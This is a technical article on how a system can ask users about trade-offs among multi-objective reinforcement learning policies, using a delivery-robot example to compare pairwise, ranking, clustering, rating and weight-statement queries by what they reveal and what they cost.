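# Query Formats for Eliciting Tradeoffs Between Multi-Objective Policies

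## The choice among policies and the five ways to ask about it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses a separate reward for each objective, such as energy output and flood risk for a reservoir, or speed and safety for a vehicle. Usually no policy is best on every objective, so the learning algorithm returns a set of policies with different strengths, and someone has to pick one. In preference elicitation, the system asks a user questions to find out which policy they want. The questions range from "which of these two is better?" to "how much does safety matter to you, in numbers?", and their format affects both how much the system learns and how soon the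 user loses patience.

An engineer could skip the questions by adding the rewards into a single number before training. This is common practice, but Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) argue against it in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. The engineer guesses how to weight the rewards, trains the agent, looks at its behaviour and adjusts the weights, without seeing most of the alternatives. The engineer also makes a trade-off that someone else should make, such as the government responsible for the reservoir. Learning a set of policies lets the right person see what is achievable before making the trade-off. In the decision-support scenario of *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), that person inspects the set by hand and picks informally, which is impractical when there are several hundred policies rather than four. Zintgraf,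 Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, complained that researchers typically left this selection step open, although a bad pick wastes the good policies already found.

### Four policies for a delivery robot

An objective is one of the quantities that count in judging a policy. A policy's value vector lists the total reward it can expect on each objective. In symbols, V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where each r holds one step's rewards (one number per objective), γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, and E averages over the luck of individual runs. Take a delivery robot that has learned four policies, with speed and safety both on a scale from 0 to 1:

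| Policy | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.0 | 1.0 |

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. All four policies are on it, since each step from A to D gives up speed and gains safety. A policy at (0.4, 0.7) would not be, because C is better on both objectives.

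Dominance can take the choice no further. To go on, the system needs the user's utility function, the user's own rule for turning a value vector into one number. The simplest kind is linear:

u = w × speed + (1 − w) × safety

The weights w and 1 − w are non-negative and set how much each objective counts. The system is not given w. D is the best policy if w is below 2/7 (about 0.29), C from there up to 0.5, B from 0.5 up to 5/7 (about 0.71), and A above that. The system therefore only needs to find which of these four intervals contains w. Estimating w as 0.70 when it is 0.52 still selects B, but estimating it as 0.49 when it is 0.51 selects C instead of B and changes both speed and safety by 0.3.

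Under a linear utility function, objectives trade off at a fixed rate, so a tenth of a point of speed is always worth the same amount of safety. Hayes and colleagues point out that this suits goods with market prices. It poorly suits someone who insists on safety of at least 0.5 but hardly cares about safety beyond that, because that person's utility function is non-linear. Zintgraf and colleagues allow a utility function of any shape, as long as utility rises with each objective.

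The difference affects which policies can be chosen. A fifth policy, E, at (0.6, 0.55) would belong to the Pareto front because nothing dominates it. But no value of w makes E the best choice, so a system that assumes linear utility would never offer it. A user who judges a robot chiefly by its lower score would still choose E, because E's lower score is 0.55 and those of B and C are only 0.5.

### The five formats

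Suppose the robot's user has linear utility with w = 0.55 but could not say so. Their utilities are then 0.665 for B, 0.635 for C, 0.55 for A and 0.45 for D. The examples below show how this user might see each format.

| Format | Question | One possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | "Policy A has speed 1.0 and safety 0.0. Policy B has speed 0.8 and safety 0.5. Which is better?" | "B." |
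| Ranking | "Put A, B, C and D in order, best first." | "B, C, A, D." |
| Clustering | "Sort A, B, C and D into good and bad." | "Good: B and C. Bad: A and D." |
| Absolute rating | "Policy B has speed 0.8 and safety 0.5. Score it from 1 to 10." | "7." |
| Direct weight statement | "Divide 100 points between speed and safety according to how much each matters to you." | "60 for speed, 40 for safety." |

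Such questions are older than multi-objective reinforcement learning. *ParetoChat* (2026) reports that in 1976 Zionts and Wallenius were inferring the weights of a linear utility function from pairwise judgements, and its review of the early interactive methods finds that they differ mainly in the kind of preference information they request. *An Ontology of Preference-Based Multiobjective Metaheuristics* (2016) distinguishes questions about solutions from questions about objectives. Only the weight statement is a question about objectives. A user can answer it quickly because they don't have to look at any policies, but they then answer without knowing what the robot can do. In the table, the user is 5 points off and still gets B, though an error of 6 points in the other direction would get them C.

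Most variants modify the pairwise question. It can allow a third answer, "about equal", for users who see no real difference. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth, "incomparable", for a user who sees that one option is faster and the other safer and declines to choose between them. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) replaces the choice with a slider between the two options, so that the user can show how strongly they lean. A slider with only three stops is equivalent to the question with the "about equal" answer. *Towards Fairness-Aware Multi-Objective Optimization* (2022) lists another format, in which the user picks the best of several options.

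In Zintgraf and colleagues' ranking question, the user first orders two policies, then adds one more to the ranking in each further round. In their "top-rank" question, the user orders only the best few policies and leaves the rest unordered. In their clustering question, the user picks the single best policy, then identifies the good and the bad ones. A rating can be just a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a weight statement can use labels such as "most important" and "less important" instead of numbers.

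Some formats fall outside the five. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) let the user set a target and a limit for each objective. A doctor planning radiotherapy might aim for more than 95% tumour coverage and refuse any plan below 90%, then adjust one of those numbers after seeing how the available plans affect the bladder.

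### What the user looks at

A question about a policy has to represent that policy somehow, and the simplest way is to give its value vector, as in the table. A chart can show many policies at once, and *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods for drawing and exploring such sets. With two objectives, a scatter plot is enough. The traffic-control problem that Zintgraf and colleagues worked on with the city of Amsterdam had 11 objectives, and 75 of the 256 simulated settings remained after the dominated ones were removed, which is too much for any single plot. Whatever the display, the questions cover only achievable policies, because asking about an unachievable one, such as a robot with speed 1.0 and safety 1.0, would waste the user's time and raise false hopes.

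Both vectors and charts leave out how the agent behaves. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example of a submarine that trades treasure against time. Neighbouring policies on its Pareto front have similar scores, but one heads left and the other right. That difference would matter to the user if, for example, the water on the right were another country's territory. Mone and colleagues record 50 runs of each policy and use software to flag pairs with similar scores but very different behaviour, which a person can then inspect.

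Value vectors also hide how much outcomes vary from run to run, because they record only averages. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, give the example of a road to the airport that takes 40 minutes nine times in ten and 3 hours otherwise, and a subway that always takes an hour. The road is faster on average, at 54 minutes, but someone with a plane to catch may prefer the subway. Hayes and colleagues distinguish users who care about the average over many runs from users who care about each single run. Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, show that the Pareto front of averages can omit policies that are optimal for some users.

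Clips of behaviour fix part of this, but a single clip can also mislead. If a policy randomly produces either excellent or terrible runs, one clip shows only one kind, so a user cannot fairly compare the policy with one that is always mediocre. Shao and colleagues propose showing a small set of runs with percentages attached. The set needs at most one more run than there are objectives, so at most three clips for the delivery robot. The average of the runs' values, weighted by these percentages, exactly equals the policy's value vector. However, the percentages need not match how often the bad runs really happen. This is harmless under the linear utility that Shao and colleagues assume, but less so for a traveller who is nervous about bad runs.

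### Four ways to count a budget

Wilde and colleagues give their robot a budget of K rounds of questions. Zintgraf and colleagues plot the utility reached against the number of queries. Both are sensible, but "format X does better for a given number of questions" can mean very little, because a question is not a fixed amount of anything. There are at least four things to count: questions, policies seen, implied pairs and minutes. (An implied pair is one "this is better than that" relation that the system extracts from a ranking or a clustering.)

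Ranking looks very efficient when measured by the number of questions. One ranking of the four robot policies settles all six pairs, while asking about each pair separately takes six questions. One clustering into two good and two bad policies settles four of the six pairs.

The advantage disappears if implied pairs are counted, because the same six pairs carry the same information however the system got them. The count also depends on which pairs are extracted. Zintgraf and colleagues extract only the neighbouring pairs from a ranking, so ten ranked policies give nine pairs. From a clustering, they pair the best policy with each good one and each good one with each bad one, so ten policies sorted into one best, four good and five bad give 4 + 4 × 5 = 24 pairs. By this count, clustering seems well over twice as informative as ranking, even though only the ranking contains the complete order.

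Counting the policies seen allows a fairer comparison between formats. In the simulations of Zintgraf and colleagues, every query adds exactly one new policy, whatever the format. A pairwise query compares the new policy with the winner of the previous query. However, this count leaves out repeat viewings. Rating the robot's four policies takes four viewings, while asking all six pairwise questions takes twelve. With 20-second clips, the ratings require 80 seconds of watching and the pairwise questions require 4 minutes.

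Query formats also differ in how long each answer takes. Zintgraf and colleagues gave 50 online workers one minute per format, and the workers answered about 15 pairwise questions but only 8 to 10 ranking or clustering ones. Each ranking or clustering answer took one and a half to nearly two times as long, so it must provide that much more information to be as efficient per minute. The pairwise format can also be slow. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots, comparing every pair required 153 comparisons, which corresponds to 18 robot configurations. Participants watched videos and completed about 41 comparisons before a 30-minute limit. At that pace, the whole set would take nearly two hours, whereas rating each configuration once takes 18 answers.

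Minutes are the best of the four counts for most purposes, but they don't measure strain. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts produced more preferences in the same time by comparing clips in groups rather than pairs, but they found it harder work. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, assign each question its own cost, then choose the question that promises the largest gain per unit of cost. This is probably the right way to set up the problem, but someone has to measure the costs first.

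### The usual argument for comparisons

Much of the field prefers relative questions to numerical ones, arguing that people find comparisons easier and answer them more consistently. Zintgraf and colleagues left ratings out of their experiments for this reason. Shao and colleagues argue that the problem would be easy if users could state weights such as "3 for scenery, 2 for traffic, 1 for road surface", but that users find such precision difficult. Other writers are more cautious. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) reports that comparisons are popular because researchers assume they are easier, and *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) calls their superiority for ranking items a "commonly held belief".

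The belief combines several claims, and some could be true without the others. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, found that across a variety of tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, comparisons were typically faster than scores and less noisy per answer, but also less informative. But *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant time advantage for comparisons among eight participants, plausibly because a comparison requires reading two captions and a rating only one. Goldberger and Rudi hold that ratings can be cheaper and easier, and that a few ratings quickly separate the promising options from the rest.

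Goldberger and Rudi warn that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different people. That worry mostly goes away when a single user is choosing a single robot, but the user's own standard for a thumbs-up may still shift from day to day. Only asking the same person repeatedly can show whether it does.

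## What each kind of answer can and cannot reveal

To learn from an answer, the system needs a response model, which is an assumption about how likely each possible answer is given the user's utility function. It then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of utility functions that made the observed answer likely and lower the probability of the others. Some properties of a utility function don't affect the answers in a given format, so the system can't learn them from that format, however many questions the user answers.

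### From a utility function to an answer

For pairwise comparisons, Zintgraf and colleagues assume that the user senses each policy's utility with a random error and picks whichever policy seems better at that moment. The errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing B over C is then

P(B over C) = Φ((u(B) − u(C)) / (√2 σ))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. This is the probit model. The delivery robot's user with w = 0.55 has utilities of 0.665 for B, 0.635 for C, 0.55 for A and 0.45 for D. If σ is 0.1, this user chooses B over C 58% of the time and B over D 94% of the time.

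The Bradley-Terry model, which Drago and colleagues describe as the most widely used in preference-based reinforcement learning, has a logistic curve in place of Φ:

P(B over C) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(B) − u(C))))

A larger β means a more reliable user. With β = 12, the two probabilities are 59% and 93%, so telling the two models apart would take a great many answers.

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, describe it as a series of choices: the user picks the best policy, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step,

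P(next pick is X) = exp(βu(X)) / (sum of exp(βu(Y)) over all policies Y still unranked)

and the probability of the whole ranking is the product of the steps. With β = 12, the robot's user gives the correct order B, C, A, D 26% of the time. The same order with B and C swapped has a probability of 20%.

Zintgraf and colleagues convert both rankings and clusterings into the pairs they imply, then apply the probit formula to each pair as if the user had answered it separately. This is an approximation. If four policies are equally good, each of the 24 possible orders should have a probability of 1/24, but multiplying the probabilities of the three neighbouring pairs, 1/2 each, gives 1/8. The problem is worse for clusterings, because one judgement affects many pairs. Suppose a user sorts ten policies into one best, four good and five bad, and one of the "good" ones is really the worst of all.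 The system treats this single mistake as five independent pieces of evidence, all false. Users who rearrange their earlier answers also produce contradictory pairs, which Zintgraf and colleagues keep in the data because they found that deleting them made no significant difference.

Ratings need thresholds. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Gaussian Processes for Ordinal Regression*, use a threshold model that generalises the probit. In its usual form, the user again senses the utility with an error and reports the grade whose range contains the result:

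P(grade j) = Φ((tⱼ − u)/σ) − Φ((tⱼ₋₁ − u)/σ)

The t's are the borders between grades, with the lowest grade starting at minus infinity and the highest ending at plus infinity. Suppose the robot's user calls a policy "poor" below 0.5, "fair" up to 0.6 and "good" above that. With σ = 0.1, they rate B good 74% of the time, fair 21% and poor 5%. A clustering with fixed standards for "good" and "bad" is a rating with two grades, and modeling it that way would avoid double counting implied pairs.

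For direct weight statements, the simplest response model treats the answer as a noisy reading of w:

stated w = true w + error

If the user states 0.60 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.05, a system with no other information assigns a 97% probability to B being the best policy. The probability falls to 71% if the standard deviation is 0.1.

### A utility model that can bend

The system also needs a way to represent utility functions that may not be linear. Zintgraf and colleagues take theirs from Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It gives every policy a normally distributed utility, and it makes the utilities of similar policies correlated. Chu and Ghahramani's example of a correlation rule, called a kernel, is

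K(x, y) = exp(−(κ/2) × squared distance between x and y)

The correlation is near 1 for policies that are close together and near 0 for distant ones. The constant κ sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance, and so how sharply the utility function can vary.

Suppose κ = 4, σ = 0.5, and every utility starts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The user then says that B is better than D. The expected utility of B rises by 0.45 and that of D falls by 0.45. The expected utility of A rises by 0.29 because A is fairly close to B and far from D. C lies between B and D, so its expected utility rises by only 0.07. The system now estimates a 70% chance that the user prefers A to D, although the user has never compared them.

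The updated distribution has no simple formula, so Chu and Ghahramani approximate it by finding the most probable set of utilities and fitting a normal distribution around that set. In this example the approximation gives 66% instead of 70%. Finding the most probable utilities is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't the best overall. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of distinct policies, so further questions about the same policies add little to it.

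This kernel does not encode that more speed is better than less. Zintgraf and colleagues add that information in two ways. They start the Gaussian process from a linear utility function with equal weights instead of from zero, and drop this starting function after the first few queries. They also add "virtual comparisons" that the user never sees, in which each queried policy beats an imaginary policy with the worst score on every objective and loses to one with the best score on every objective.

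### What unlimited answers leave open

| Format | What unlimited answers can settle | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | The order of the policies, and the gaps between them in units of the user's noise | The zero and the unit of utility |
| Ranking | The same, for a user with one utility function | The same |
| Clustering | Which group each policy belongs to | The order inside a group, if the user sorts consistently |
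| Absolute rating | Which policies get higher grades | The zero and the unit of utility, and so the absolute position of the thresholds |
| Direct weight statement | The average stated weight | Any curvature, and any constant bias in the statements |

Adding 5 to every utility doesn't change any comparison, and neither does doubling every utility together with σ. The best policy stays the best, but the ambiguity matters when deciding whether an improvement is worth another minute of the user's time. A Gaussian process outputs specific utilities, but their zero and unit come from its starting assumptions.

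The system can infer the gaps in the first row only if the user makes mistakes. A perfectly consistent user with w = 0.55 answers all six questions about the robot's four policies exactly as a user with w = 0.60 would, so the system could never tell them apart. An inconsistent user chooses B over C 58% of the time and B over D 94% of the time. If the noise is equal for all policies, these rates show that D is much further behind B than C is. But if C is hard to judge, the 58% rate could hide a large gap between B and C.

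Asking which of two preferences is stronger could measure gaps without relying on noise. *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding* (Hüllermeier and Słowiński, 2024) lists statements of the form "a is preferred to z more than c is preferred to d" among the judgements a decision maker can give. It also lists rank statements, such as that one alternative should be among the best 5%.

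A rating depends on both the user's utility for a policy and the user's private thresholds for each grade. If all of a user's grades drop by one point, the user may like the policies less or may have become stricter, and we cannot tell which from the grades alone. But because of these thresholds, ratings can also show that no policy is good enough. A user can rate all four policies "poor", whereas a comparison always produces a winner or a tie.

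The order within a group stays hidden only while the groups stay the same. If the user occasionally moves B or C into "bad", how often each one is moved gradually reveals which is better. The system can also ask the user to sort only B and C into one good and one bad policy, which is equivalent to a pairwise comparison.

Stated weights have the most serious limitation, because they commit the user to the fixed exchange rate of a linear utility function. A user who gives speed a weight of 60 and safety 40 implies that 0.1 of speed is worth 0.15 of safety, whether the robot is reckless or extremely safe. Many users probably mean something vaguer by "importance", which Hüllermeier and Słowiński treat as a separate kind of weight. Repeating the question averages out random error but not a constant bias. Later sections cover how large such biases are.

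How much a single answer reveals also depends on which utility functions the system considers possible. *Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008) keeps every utility function that fits the answers. It calls a preference necessary if it holds under all the remaining functions, and possible if it holds under at least one. The functions are additive, meaning that they sum a separate contribution from each objective, but each contribution can follow any non-decreasing curve.

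Suppose the robot's user says that B is better than C. If utility is linear, w must be above 0.5, which settles four of the six pairs: B beats C and D, C beats D, and A beats D. If the contributions can be nonlinear, the answer settles only that B beats C. The user might, for example, value the last step in safety, from 0.8 to 1.0, so much that they like D best. Much of what a comparison seems to reveal under a linear model therefore comes from assuming linearity.

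### A user who cares about the worse score

The fifth policy, E, from earlier was on the Pareto front, but no value of w made it the best choice. Both facts still hold if its safety rises from 0.55 to 0.6. Under a linear utility function, E then has a utility of 0.6 for every w, while the better of B and C always has a utility of at least 0.65.

A user who judges a robot only by the lower of its two scores would value E at 0.6, B and C at 0.5 each, and A and D at 0.

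Two comparisons are enough to show that this user's utility function is not linear. The user prefers E to B, which under a linear function requires w to be below 1/3, and prefers E to C, which requires w to be above 2/3. No value of w satisfies both. If asked for weights instead, this user would probably say 50–50, since both objectives matter equally to them. The system would accept w = 0.5, find B and C tied at 0.65 and pick one of them. The user would get a robot whose lower score is 0.5 instead of 0.6, and the system could not tell from the answer that a linear function was wrong for this user.

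A ranking reveals the same contradiction if E comes first. Ratings reveal it if E gets a higher grade than both B and C. A clustering reveals it if only E is grouped as "good", but not if B, C and E all are, since that answer is compatible with a linear utility function.

Noise makes the contradiction less obvious, because the system can treat answers that don't fit as errors. Suppose the user compares E with each of B and C five times and chooses E every time. Under the linear Bradley-Terry model with β = 12, the best fit is w = 0.5, and the probability of these ten answers is about 1 in 32,000. If the system also estimates β, it can fit the answers as random guesses, which raises the probability to 1 in 1,024. Under the user's true utility function, the probability is about 1 in 14. The system therefore needs some repeated comparisons and a model that can represent a curved utility function.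 A Gaussian process can do this, and it places a peak near E.

Greco and colleagues describe what an analyst can do when no utility function fits the answers. In the older method they extend, each objective's contribution to utility is piecewise linear, and a linear program finds the smallest errors that would reconcile the answers. For the two comparisons above, a linear utility function needs an error of 0.05 in the value of E. The analyst can then allow more segments, ask the user to reconsider, or accept an imperfect fit. Here, letting each contribution bend at 1/3 and 2/3 helps, but letting it bend only at 0.5 does not.

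If the robot may choose between B and C at random, a coin toss every morning dominates E, with an average speed of 0.65 and an average safety of 0.65. Drago and colleagues note that linear weights can recover the whole front when the achievable values form a convex set, as they do when policies may randomise. Weights are still not sufficient, because at w = 0.5 every mixture of B and C is worth 0.65, including B alone, so no value of w singles out the coin toss. A user who applies the lower-score rule to averages wants exactly that mixture, and the system needs a curved utility function to find it.

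A user who applies the rule to each day separately doesn't want the coin toss. If each policy performs the same every day, the toss gives B or C each day, and the lower of the two scores is 0.5, while E would give 0.6. Before discarding E, the system should find out which kind of user it has by asking for one comparison between E and the coin toss.

### Comparing whole policies with an idle robot

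Comparisons that include random mixtures of policies can also measure a user's preferences. Shao and colleagues assume linear utility and a user who answers "indistinguishable" when two policies differ by no more than a small amount ε. Their method mixes other policies with a "do nothing" policy that has a value of zero on every objective.

In a simplified version, the robot's user, with w = 0.55 and ε = 0.01, first says that A is better than D. The system then asks them to compare D, worth 0.45, with a mixture worth 0.55p, in which the robot follows A with probability p and otherwise stays in the garage. At p = 0.5 and p = 0.75 the user prefers D. At p = 0.875 they prefer the mixture, and at p = 0.8125 they can't tell the difference. D is therefore worth about 0.8125 times as much as A, so the five comparisons give an estimate of w = 0.552, almost exactly the true weight, without the user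 stating a number.

With k objectives, the system needs up to k policies whose value vectors point in sufficiently different directions, and it finds each ratio by the same kind of search. Shao and colleagues prove that the number of questions grows in proportion to k log(k/ε), where ε is the smallest difference the user can detect. Doubling the number of objectives therefore slightly more than doubles the number of questions. The guarantee on quality is weaker because their bound on lost utility shrinks only with the cube root of ε, so halving the bound requires a user who can detect differences one-eighth as large. They do not know whether this rate is the best possible.

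A policy's full description lists an action for every state, and nobody could judge a car's safety from such a list. Shao and colleagues replace it with the small weighted set of runs introduced earlier. The mathematical guarantee carries over unchanged because the set has the same average value as the policy. A random sample of runs would be easier to produce but could miss rare events. Someone who cares only about crashes might see none in the samples from either policy and have no basis for choosing between them.

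The proof assumes that users give the same answers to both representations and judge a mixture by its average. The second assumption is doubtful for a robot that sometimes fails to turn up. The method also cannot detect nonlinear utility. To the user who cares about the lower score, A, D and their mixtures with the idle robot are all worth zero, so this user would answer "indistinguishable" to the first mixture and the system would accept whatever p it tried first. Comparisons can show that a model is wrong only if the system asks for more of them than it needs to fit that model.

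### When the user cannot compare

Standard preference-based reinforcement learning discards a question if the user declines to choose. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) aims to model such users with Gaussian processes, accounting for limits on the differences they can discern and for their several conflicting utilities. Drago and colleagues instead include "incomparable" as a separate answer in their response model.

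The model gives each option a separate utility on each of the d objectives and takes the differences between the two options' utilities. Each answer gets a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. In the examples below, utilities are ten times the robot's scores, and the constants are a = 1, b = 0 and g = 0.5.

| Answer | Score | B against C | E against a policy at (0.4, 0.4) |
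|---|---|---|---|
| First is better | Half the sum of the differences | 8% | 66% |
| Second is better | Minus half the sum of the differences | 8% | 1% |
| About equal | a | 21% | 24% |
| Incomparable | g√d × (standard deviation of the differences) + b | 64% | 9% |

B is better on one objective and C on the other, so the differences between them are widely spread across objectives and "incomparable" is the most likely answer. E beats the last policy by the same amount on both objectives, so there is no spread. With a single objective and no "incomparable" answer, the model reduces to a known version of Bradley-Terry with ties, or to plain Bradley-Terry if ties are also removed.

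Drago and colleagues use this model to learn the objectives themselves, which makes the fitting much harder. An "incomparable" answer could mean that the first option is better on objective 1 and worse on objective 2, or the other way round, and both explanations fit equally well. The explanation halfway between them, that the options are equal on both objectives, fits badly. A convex problem never has a bad solution halfway between two good ones, so the fitting problem cannot be convex. Drago and colleagues prove that this holds for any four-answer model that behaves sensibly in extreme cases, whenever there are two or more objectives.

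A computer may find only a local optimum. The bound on the resulting error includes a term proportional to the frequency of "incomparable" answers, and more data does not shrink that term. For two objectives, Drago and colleagues avoid local optima by solving a manageable number of convex problems. They leave the question open for three or more.

A perfect fit always identifies the sum of an option's utilities, but it does not fully determine the individual utilities. With two objectives, the answers do not determine which objective is which or the absolute size of the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many sets of utilities produce the same answers, because the probabilities depend only on the sum and the spread of the differences. Differences of (2, −1, −1) and of about (1.73, −1.73, 0) have the same sum and spread, so no number of answers can distinguish them. The guarantees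 about finding Pareto-optimal policies weaken accordingly, and Drago and colleagues say these guarantees become vacuous beyond three objectives. They suspect that four possible answers are too few to identify many objectives.

These limits don't apply to the delivery robot, because the system already has its value vectors. But "incomparable" is also less useful there. Every pair of policies on a Pareto front involves a conflict, so a user could truthfully give this answer to all six questions, and the system would learn nothing about w. A better reason to offer it is that it can improve the user's other answers. Drago and colleagues cite experiments by Tversky and Shafir (1992), in which people put off decisions more often when the options conflicted, and work by Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2022), in which participants chose more consistently when they were allowed to defer than when they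 had to choose.

### Users with more than one set of preferences

For a user with a single utility function, unlimited rankings reveal no more than unlimited pairwise comparisons. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the probability that B appears above C in a ranking equals the Bradley-Terry probability. Rankings reveal more than comparisons when the answers come from a mixture of utility functions.

Suppose a couple share the robot and its account. One has w = 0.9 and ranks the policies A, B, C, D, while the other has w = 0.1 and ranks them D, C, B, A. If each answers half of the pairwise questions without mistakes, every pair splits 50–50. A single user who was indifferent between the policies would produce the same data. Rankings separate the two cases because the couple give only two of the 24 possible orders. One person's preferences can also be a mixture. Myers and colleagues mention a usually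 timid driver who becomes more aggressive when in a hurry.

Building on earlier mathematical work, Myers and colleagues show that rankings of K options can identify a mixture of M utility functions if

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

where the half-brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. Rankings of six are enough for two utility functions, and rankings of eight are enough for six. The result holds for unlimited answers and leaves aside exceptional coincidences. It identifies each utility function only up to an added constant, together with its share of the answers. It is also a sufficient condition, so it doesn't show that shorter rankings must fail.

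The experiments give stronger evidence for using a mixture model than for using rankings. Myers and colleagues simulated 100 pairs of users, each pair answering 15 rankings of six options. The error of a model with two utility functions fell steadily, while a model with one made no progress. They also ran a study in which 24 people ranked simulated moon landings and another in which 26 people ranked clips of a robot putting away a banana. Both studies compared ways of choosing ranking questions. Choosing informative questions reduced the data needed by about 35% in the first study and 10% in the second, but neither study compared rankings with pairwise comparisons.

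A practical system would also have to know the number of utility functions in advance, or try several numbers and see which fits best. Users might also be reluctant to rank six options at once. Myers and colleagues suggest building each ranking from a series of pairwise comparisons instead. This works because the system knows that all the comparisons in a series came from the same person in the same mood. A pairwise system that records which answers belong to the same sitting may therefore gain much of the advantage of rankings on this point.

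## How much one question teaches

An answer is useful to the system to the extent that it narrows the range of plausible weights. Information theory measures how wide that range is by its entropy, written H and counted in bits. Ruling out half of a set of equally likely possibilities lowers the entropy by one bit, and ruling out three-quarters lowers it by two. The information gain of a question is the fall in entropy that the system expects before it hears the answer:

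information gain = H(w) − average of H(w once the answer is in)

The average weights each possible answer by its probability. The same quantity can be calculated from the answers instead of the weights:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer if w were known)

Here H(answer) is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible answers, and the last term is the unpredictability from the user's mistakes. The best question is one whose answer the system can't predict but the user can give reliably. One of Wilde and colleagues' two rules for choosing questions is to draw many samples of weights from the current estimate and show the user the pair of paths with the largest gain. If the user makes no mistakes, the last term is zero and the gain is the entropy of the answer, which is at most one bit for a two-way choice.

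### Six orders instead of twenty-four

Suppose the system in the delivery robot example starts with no information about w, so every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For each pair of policies, the user is indifferent at one value of w. The user's choice between the two shows whether w is above or below that value. The six pairs give only five distinct values, because B ties with C and A ties with D at w = 1/2. These five values divide the range into six intervals, each with its own ranking of the policies.

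| w | Order, best first | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2/7 | D, C, B, A | 28.6% |
| 2/7 to 5/13 | C, D, B, A | 9.9% |
| 5/13 to 1/2 | C, B, D, A | 11.5% |
| 1/2 to 8/13 | B, C, A, D | 11.5% |
| 8/13 to 5/7 | B, A, C, D | 9.9% |
| Above 5/7 | A, B, C, D | 28.6% |

Four policies can be ordered in 24 ways, but a consistent user with linear utility can only give these six. A full ranking therefore provides 2.41 bits of information, not log₂ 24 = 4.58. The table below gives the figures for the other questions. The last column shows the chance of picking the user's best policy after hearing the answer. Before any question, that chance is 29%.

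| Question | Possible answers | Bits about w | Chance of picking the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is C or D better? | 2 | 0.86 | 57% |
| Is B or C better? | 2 | 1.00 | 57% |
| Which two are good and which two bad? | 3 | 1.55 | 69% |
| Which of the four is best? | 4 | 1.99 | 100% |
| What is the full order? | 6 | 2.41 | 100% |
| What is w, if the answer is always within 0.1? | Any number | About 2.3 | 85% |

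The last row follows from the width of the interval that the statement leaves. If the true weight is within 0.1 of the stated one, it lies in an interval 0.2 wide, which is a fifth of the range, and log₂ 5 is 2.3. (Near 0 and 1 the gain is a little larger, because part of the interval falls outside the range.)

More bits about w don't always lead to a better choice. The weight statement gives more information than "which is best?" but leads to the wrong policy 15% of the time, because an interval 0.2 wide often contains a border between two policies. The full ranking gives 0.43 bits more than "which is best?", but those extra bits only describe the order of the policies the user won't get. A system that only has to pick a policy should count only bits about which policy is best. By that count, the two-and-two grouping gives 1.12 bits, slightly more than the 1.00 from a single comparison between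 B and C.

Comparisons can recover the ranking one step at a time. The system first asks about B and C. If C is better, it asks about C and D, and if C is better again, it asks about B and D. If B is better, it asks about B and A, and if B is better again, it asks about C and A. Two questions are enough if A or D is best, and three are needed otherwise, so the average is 2 + 3/7 = 2.43. No scheme of yes-or-no questions has a lower average. Finding only the best policy always takes two questions. A ranking therefore gives almost two and a half times as much information per question as a comparison, but a user who answers comparisons two and a half times as fast as ranking questions gives the system just as much information per minute.

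The ranking provides more information if the utility function could have any increasing shape. All 24 orders of the four policies are then possible, and if they are equally likely, the ranking provides the full 4.58 bits. A comparison still provides at most one bit, and sorting four policies by comparisons takes 4.67 questions on average.

A slider can in principle exceed all of these figures. In the noise-free model of Wilde and colleagues, the user moves the slider in proportion to the gap between the two options, measured against the largest gap between any two. Someone with w = 0.55 would put it 14% of the way from the middle towards B when comparing B with C. No other w gives that answer, so one question finds the weight exactly. But some users push the slider all the way before the gap reaches its maximum. A user who does so at 70% of the largest gap would give the same 14% with w =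 0.53, so the system has to learn this habit along with the weight. For error-free users, Wilde and colleagues prove only that the worst-case error with a slider is never larger than with plain choices on the same pairs.

### Cutting a space with more than two objectives

With three objectives, the possible weights form a triangle, and each comparison cuts it along a straight line. With N objectives, the weights have N − 1 free dimensions and the cut is a flat surface. An error-free answer rules out all the weights on one side of the cut.

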